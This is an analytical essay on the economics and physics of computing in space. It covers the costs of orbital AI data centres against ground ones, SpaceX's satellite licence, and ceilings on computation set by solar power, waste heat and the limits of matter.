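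**Chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground, which limits the possible saving.** If everything else in orbit were free, the total would still be $25.6 billion, 32% less than on the grid. At today's chip prices, then, moving to orbit could not make computing several times cheaper.

### Power from steady sunlight

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and Forethought assumes that a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit receives it 95% of the time. A panel at a good site on the ground gets the equivalent of about 1,000 watts per square metre for 28% of the time, so the orbital panel produces about 4.6 times as much energy. KSBY's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026) cites Google's figure of up to eight times, which would hold at a cloudier site where panels average 16% of their rated output.

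The panels have to be launched, and cheap silicon cells wear out quickly in orbit. Forethought assumes that they lose 8% of their output a year, so an array has to start out 52% larger than it needs to be at the end of five years. The cost of the electricity is then:

**cost per MWh = (price of the array + its mass × launch price) ÷ energy supplied in five years**

For each kilowatt of continuous power, a solar array like those on Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites, weighs 17.6 kilograms and costs about $1,200. A lighter design would weigh 8.4 kilograms and cost about $750.

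| Launch price per kg | Starlink-type array | Lighter array |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (today) | $628 per MWh | $306 per MWh |
| $250 | $128 | $65 |
| $100 | $67 | $36 |
| $50 | $47 | $27 |

To beat off-grid power on the ground, orbital solar power needs a lower launch price than the roughly $250 per kilogram that Forethought estimates. Forethought compares satellites with a ground system of solar panels and gas backup at $128 per megawatt-hour, but that figure spreads the ground system's whole cost over five years. With realistic lifetimes and a 7% return to investors, the same system supplies power for about $61 per megawatt-hour. To match that with the same return, a Starlink-type array would need a launch price of about $57 per kilogram, and a lighter array about $170. Forethought's full cost model avoids this problem by spreading ground construction over 20 years.

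Google set a similar threshold in November 2025, when it announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its TPU chips on satellites. Its paper projected that launch prices could fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, Google estimated, launching and running a satellite would cost roughly as much per kilowatt as a ground data centre spends on energy. By the formula above, a Starlink-type array launched at $200 per kilogram would supply power for about $107 per megawatt-hour, roughly twice the grid price in the one-gigawatt example, so it would compete only where grid electricity is expensive.

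### How a radiator works in a vacuum

With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to pump it from the chips to large panels that emit infrared radiation. A panel emits from both faces, but it also absorbs sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared. Forethought calculates the heat it can remove per square metre as:

**net heat removed = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(A × S + σT_E⁴)**

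Here ε is the share of ideal infrared emission the panel achieves (0.92 for white paint) and α is the share of sunlight it absorbs (0.09). S is the strength of sunlight and A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects. F is about a quarter and accounts for how much of the panel's view the Earth fills. T is the panel's temperature and T_E is the Earth's effective temperature, about 253 kelvin.

At 20°C, the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, for a net 633. At 40°C, the net is 866. The formula slightly overstates both net figures because it multiplies the Earth's infrared by α. It should use ε, since a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. This correction lowers each figure by about 48 watts, but turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would more than make up for the loss.

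A gigawatt of computing would therefore need about 1.2–1.6 square kilometres of radiator, much less than the roughly 8 square kilometres of Starlink-type solar panels it would need. Hotter radiators could be smaller still, but chips automatically slow down at about 83–85°C, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40–60°C.

The radiators' mass is less certain than their area. The International Space Station's radiators remove only about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought expects carbon-fibre panels to reach 175–360 watts per kilogram, including pipes and pumps, and puts the radiators at 2–4.5% of the total cost. If engineers could do no better than the space station's design, a gigawatt would need about 77,000 tonnes of radiators. At $100 per kilogram, launching the extra mass would cost about $7 billion, nearly three times the saving over the grid. Forethought puts the extra cost at $3.5 billion,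 which would also cancel the saving. At $50 per kilogram, the extra mass would use up about half of the saving. Cooling is therefore unlikely to rule out orbital computing, but the case for it at a launch price of $100 per kilogram depends on radiators that engineers have tested only on the ground.

### Chips that nobody can repair

If 9% of a satellite fleet's chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, 62% still work after five years. Forethought allows for this by adding 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. It reasons that a ground operator has to buy the same replacement chips but can install them in existing racks, while an orbital operator also has to pay for new panels, radiators and launches.

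This treatment favours orbit if technicians on the ground can fix many failures cheaply. They can replace a loose cable or faulty power supply that has disabled a working chip, but in orbit the owner loses the chip too. Over five years, a fleet that loses 9% of its chips a year does about 80% of the work it would do without failures, so the owner would need 25% more chips to make up the difference. If ground repairs cost almost nothing, those extra chips would add $6.5 billion to the orbital total. The $100 scenario would then cost $41.5 billion, more than the grid, and the $50 scenario would cost $36.8 billion, about the same as on the ground.

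Radiation could raise the failure rate. Google exposed its Trillium TPU to a proton beam and found no permanent faults up to 15 kilorads, about 20 times the dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at an altitude of 550 kilometres. High-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2 kilorads, only 2.7 times that five-year dose. At 800 kilometres a shielded chip receives a higher dose, 1–2 kilorads a year, so within one or two years its memory could reach the level at which problems began. These results come from small samples, and no company has run thousands of AI chips in orbit for five years.

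Computers in orbit would also be less useful for training large models until somebody demonstrates faster links between satellites. Laser links now carry about 1–100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, far too little for the thousands of chips in a large training run to exchange updates after every step. Suncatcher's satellites would fly about a kilometre apart or less, which might allow 1–2 terabits a second for each pair of transceivers. Starcloud, a start-up that put an Nvidia H100 in orbit in 2025, proposes instead to dock 40-megawatt modules to a single station. Answering users' requests is easier, because each request is largely independent and the signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach the ground.

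### How launch and chip prices change the ranking

Launch costs depend mainly on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship, a very large two-stage rocket still in testing. Forethought assumes that each one costs $90 million to build, with two-thirds of that for the booster:

**launch cost per kg = (booster cost ÷ its flights + ship cost ÷ its flights + cost of each flight) ÷ payload**

The following table applies this to Forethought's $100 design, changing only the launch cost. Judging by the radiators' share of its mass, the design weighs about 35 kilograms per kilowatt, or 48 with replacements, so each extra $100 per kilogram of launch cost adds about $4.8 billion.

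| Rocket | Launch cost per kg | Five-year cost of one gigawatt | Compared with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's launch price | about $1,500 | $102 billion | +172% |
| Starship, used once | $475 | $53 billion | +41% |
| Booster flies 10 times, ship once | $228 | $41 billion | +9% |
| Both fly 10 times | $93 | $35 billion | −8% |
| Both fly 25 times | $51 | $33 billion | −13% |
| Both fly 100 times | $19 | $31 billion | −17% |

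The design breaks even with grid power when launch costs about $150 per kilogram. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to reuse not only Starship's booster but also its upper stage, which returns from orbit much faster and hotter, and fly the upper stage several times. The company's Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, with a record of more than 30, but Falcon's upper stage flies only once. Going from moderate to extreme reuse of Starship would help much less than achieving moderate reuse, because launch would by then be a small part of the total cost.

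These figures are SpaceX's own costs, and other companies would have to pay whatever it charges. Forethought estimates that competitors are three to five years behind SpaceX on the main milestones. During that time, SpaceX could set its prices so that computing in orbit costs rivals about as much as computing on the ground, and keep the saving.

If both operators buy the same number of chips, the price of chips changes the size of the saving but not which option is cheaper. The next table uses Forethought's three orbital scenarios and varies the price of computing hardware.

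| Cost of chips and servers | Orbit at $250 per kg | Orbit at $100 per kg | Orbit at $50 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | +17% | −4% | −12% |
| Today's | +28% | −7% | −19% |
| Half | +43% | −10% | −29% |
| A tenth | +73% | −18% | −50% |

Cheap chips thus make location more important and unrepaired failures less expensive. If ground repairs were nearly free, the $100 scenario would be cheaper than the grid only with chips that cost less than about $10 billion per gigawatt.

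Delays on the ground could matter more than any of these savings. Avoiding a year's wait for a grid connection would be worth about $5.1 billion, so an owner who went to orbit to avoid it could pay up to about $260 per kilogram for launch and still break even. But the satellites would have to be available sooner than a private gas or solar plant, which they are not yet.

### SpaceX's licence and rocket

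On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX has to launch one by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The AI1 satellites in the constellation, called Starmind, would follow a dawn-dusk orbit (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). SpaceX had argued for the plan in March by citing "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling" (SpaceX, 2026, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*).

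The licence removes one obstacle to large-scale orbital computing but is weak evidence about how soon it will arrive, because a single satellite is enough to meet the 2033 deadline. The last two years of the schedule would require launching up to 250,000 satellites a year, about 100 times the roughly 2,500 Starlinks that SpaceX launched in 2025. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would be 70–75 metres in size and orbit at 500–1,002 kilometres. By Forethought's estimates, radiation in the upper part of that range would be harmful to AI memory.

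If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, a million of them would provide 100 gigawatts. At 35 kilograms per kilowatt, they would weigh 3.5 million tonnes and take about 23,000 Starship flights to launch. If satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take nearly 5,000 flights a year. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030 and SpaceX puts about 4 gigawatts of computing in orbit during 2031. In its fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in 2027 and up to 100 gigawatts are operating in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship was still making test flights in mid-November 2026, so the fast scenario leaves almost no room for setbacks, and it would also require several years of the industry's present output of AI chips. Forethought expects little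 of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030 but thinks much of the new capacity built in the 2030s could go there.

Crowding and pollution would grow with the number of satellites. A million satellites would be about 50 times the number now in orbit, and a chain of collisions could make some orbits unusable. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide, which may damage the ozone layer. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would leave 30 to 70 times as much of this oxide as the satellite networks companies already plan. Operators could avoid this pollution by moving dead satellites to higher orbits, though this would take some fuel.

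### A petawatt in orbit

Orbit removes most of the waste-heat limit on computing, but having to launch satellites from Earth would create another limit. At 35 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites with a petawatt of computing would weigh 35 billion tonnes. Replacing them every five years would take about 130,000 Starship launches a day.

Forethought estimates that launch costs can't fall below about $13 per kilogram, the cost of propellant and ground operations. At that price, launches alone would cost roughly three-quarters of today's world output every year. Each launch burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, about a fifth of it methane. Unless SpaceX made the methane from captured carbon dioxide, the launches would emit around three times as much carbon dioxide as humanity's fossil fuels and industry do now.

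Lighter, longer-lasting satellites could reduce these numbers by perhaps a factor of ten or more. Even so, a build-out much larger than a petawatt would almost certainly have to get its material from the Moon, asteroids or other planets. Launch prices would then matter only for the first machines, and growth would depend on how quickly factories in space could copy themselves.

### The ceiling set by power

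SpaceX has called its constellation the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026). In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available to its planet, and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star. The Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times 100 gigawatts.

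Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, converts each level into a ceiling on computation:

**C = f × P × η**

P is the civilisation's total power in watts, f is the share it devotes to computing, and η is the energy efficiency in FLOP/J. The table uses f = 1, the case where all the power goes to computing. The last column uses the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit at 8-bit precision, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

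| Power source | P (watts) | C at today's 10¹² FLOP/J | C at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s |
| Sharma's planetary level | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10³¹ |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁴¹ |

Sharma gives 10¹⁶ watts as roughly the power a planet receives from its star, but the Earth receives 17 times that. Even 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat would be more than the Earth could tolerate, since about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts of added heat would warm the surface by 1°C. Waste heat therefore limits computers on the ground to about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s at today's efficiency.

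The share f must also include energy lost in collection. With solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, f cannot exceed 0.2, which lowers the ceilings in the last three rows by a factor of five. Better collectors could recover most of that loss, because thermodynamics allows a converter at room temperature to turn a little over 90% of sunlight into useful work.

From the first row, Sharma concludes that the difference between actual and possible computation is "overwhelmingly an allocation problem". Humanity has enough energy, but it doesn't have the hardware. At Forethought's price, chips and servers that could use 20 terawatts would cost about $510 trillion, four times world output. The formula gives the limit set by power, and other inputs can set much lower limits.

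### Material and construction time

A shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, about 550 million times the Earth's surface. It would have to be a swarm of separate satellites, because a rigid shell would not hold together or stay centred on the Sun. If the collectors weighed only 100 grams per square metre, like the solar film that Binder designed for the ground, they would have nearly two-fifths of the Moon's mass. Complete satellites as heavy as Forethought's, with 20% efficient panels, would need almost half the Earth's mass.

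The mix of elements would matter as much as the total mass. Binder's ground-based system uses about 900 million tonnes of copper per petawatt. At that rate, a system with 20% efficient panels around the whole Sun would need a mass of copper nearly equal to the Moon's. Designers would have to build almost everything from common elements such as silicon, aluminium, iron, carbon and oxygen. The collector area needed is proportional to the square of the distance from the Sun, so moving closer would shrink the collectors but also make them hotter.

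Taking all of Mercury apart for building material would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to overcome its gravity. A civilisation with a petawatt to spare would need 57 million years to supply that energy, while the Sun's whole output would supply it in about 80 minutes. Construction on this scale is therefore possible only if each new collector helps to power the launch of the next.

The number of doublings then sets the construction time. Going from AI's 30 gigawatts in 2026 to the Sun's output takes 54 doublings.

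| Growth in power | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | about 1,250 years |
| 1.8-fold a year, the recent pace for AI | 63 years |
| Doubling every year | 54 years |
| Doubling every 16 days | 2.3 years |

The shorter times are results of arithmetic rather than forecasts, because a trip between planets usually takes months and an industry spread across the solar system could hardly double every 16 days. The start of the process is harder to date than the later stages, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself in space.

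### Cold surroundings

Around a star, energy comes in at a fixed rate and the same amount of heat has to leave. A complete swarm can lose heat only outwards, because its inner side faces other warm satellites. Its area therefore fixes its temperature:

**Sun's output = area × σT⁴**

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the swarm's outer surface would be about 120°C, too hot for present chips. Keeping the computers cooler would require a larger swarm. The table assumes ideal radiators that weigh 100 grams per square metre.

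| Temperature | Distance from the Sun | Mass of radiators | Time for light to cross | Bits erased per joule, relative to 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K (120°C) | 1 (Earth's distance) | 0.4 Moons | 17 minutes | 0.76 |
| 300 K (27°C) | 1.7 | 1.1 Moons | 29 minutes | 1 |
| 77 K (−196°C) | 26 | 3 Earths | 7 hours | 3.9 |
| 30 K (−243°C) | 172 | 140 Earths | 2 days | 10 |

The last column applies to computers that operate at the Landauer limit. Halving their temperature doubles the number of bits that a joule can erase, but requires 16 times the radiator area to shed the same heat, so each square metre of radiator supports an eighth as many erasures. A builder would therefore choose cold computers far from the Sun if energy were scarce, and hot ones close to it if material were.

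In the late 1990s, Robert Bradbury proposed a design that uses several temperatures at once. His "Matrioshka brain", named after Russian nesting dolls, consists of swarms inside swarms. The innermost runs on sunlight, and each of the others runs on heat from the one inside it. Nesting extracts more useful work from the same light if each layer wastes much of what it receives. It would add little to an efficient single layer, which would already have captured most of the available work. The total energy stays the same, and all of the heat still has to leave from the outermost layer.

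The coldest heat sink in the sky today is the cosmic microwave background, which is at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that a civilisation might therefore save its energy for the far future, when the same energy could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits. Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this argument assumes entropy can go only into the background. Much of the matter in the present universe has not reached maximum entropy, and a computer could use it to erase bits now. Waiting would not let it erase more. Their reply removes the main reason to wait, though computers in the solar system would still need radiators to carry away ordinary waste heat.

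### Communication delay

Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance. If every part had to exchange updates before the next step, an AI training run across the swarm could complete about 26,000 steps in 300 days. Epoch AI calculated that a network spanning the Earth could complete 240 million. The swarm could perform about 4 × 10⁴¹ operations every 17 minutes at today's efficiency, so nearly all of its work would have to be large calculations that depend little on one another.

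Sandberg examined this trade-off in a 1999 paper on planet-sized and star-sized computers, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Packing the parts closely shortens the delays but leaves less surface for removing heat, and spreading them out does the reverse. A star-scale computer would therefore behave more like many separate machines than one very fast machine. Its total FLOP/s would overstate what it could do on any problem whose steps depend on one another.

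### The ultimate limits of matter

Physics also limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute, however much power it has. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's relation between mass and energy with quantum mechanics to estimate the most information that matter could process:

**Bremermann's limit = mc² ÷ h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram**

Here c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Seth Lloyd reached a similar figure in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), using a theorem about how quickly a quantum system can change from one distinguishable state to another. The maximum rate is proportional to the system's energy E:

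**Lloyd's limit = 4E ÷ h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram**

The two limits differ by a factor of four because they define a step of computation differently. Both are about 10³⁷ times what Forethought's satellites could do per kilogram. One kilogram at Lloyd's limit would perform over a trillion times as many operations per second as today's chips could if powered by the Sun's whole output.

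Nobody knows how to build anything like Lloyd's computer. Its whole mass would have to take part in the calculation as energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd's limit also considers only the energy a computer contains and leaves out the energy it uses up. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, his one-kilogram computer would need about 4,000 times the Sun's power output and would have to shed all of it as heat. Power and cooling would therefore stop a star-scale computer from growing long before Lloyd's limit did, unless its operations were almost perfectly reversible.

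### Why dollar prices stop being informative

At today's cost of $7.5 billion a year per gigawatt, running computers on the Sun's whole output would cost about 3 × 10²⁷ dollars a year, more than 20 trillion times world output. The calculation is correct but almost useless for planning, because a price measures what buyers would give up for one more unit in the existing economy. A build-out this large would replace that economy and change the price of every input along the way.

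A forecaster could arrive at almost any total cost by choosing which of today's prices to hold fixed. Wages would have little effect if machines did the work, and launch prices would not matter once factories in space used local material. The return that investors require would depend on how quickly the factories could copy themselves, so it would be very high during construction and low once all the sunlight was in use.

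Some inputs would still be scarcer than others, and their relative values would guide design as prices do now. Economists call such a value a shadow price, the extra output that one more unit of an input would allow. The most important shadow prices for a star-scale computer would be those of a joule, a kilogram and an hour of delay. For example, cooling a swarm that operates at the Landauer limit from 300 to 77 kelvin would allow 3.9 times as many operations per joule but require 230 times as much radiator. That would be worthwhile only if energy were scarce and the matter for the extra radiators had almost no other use.
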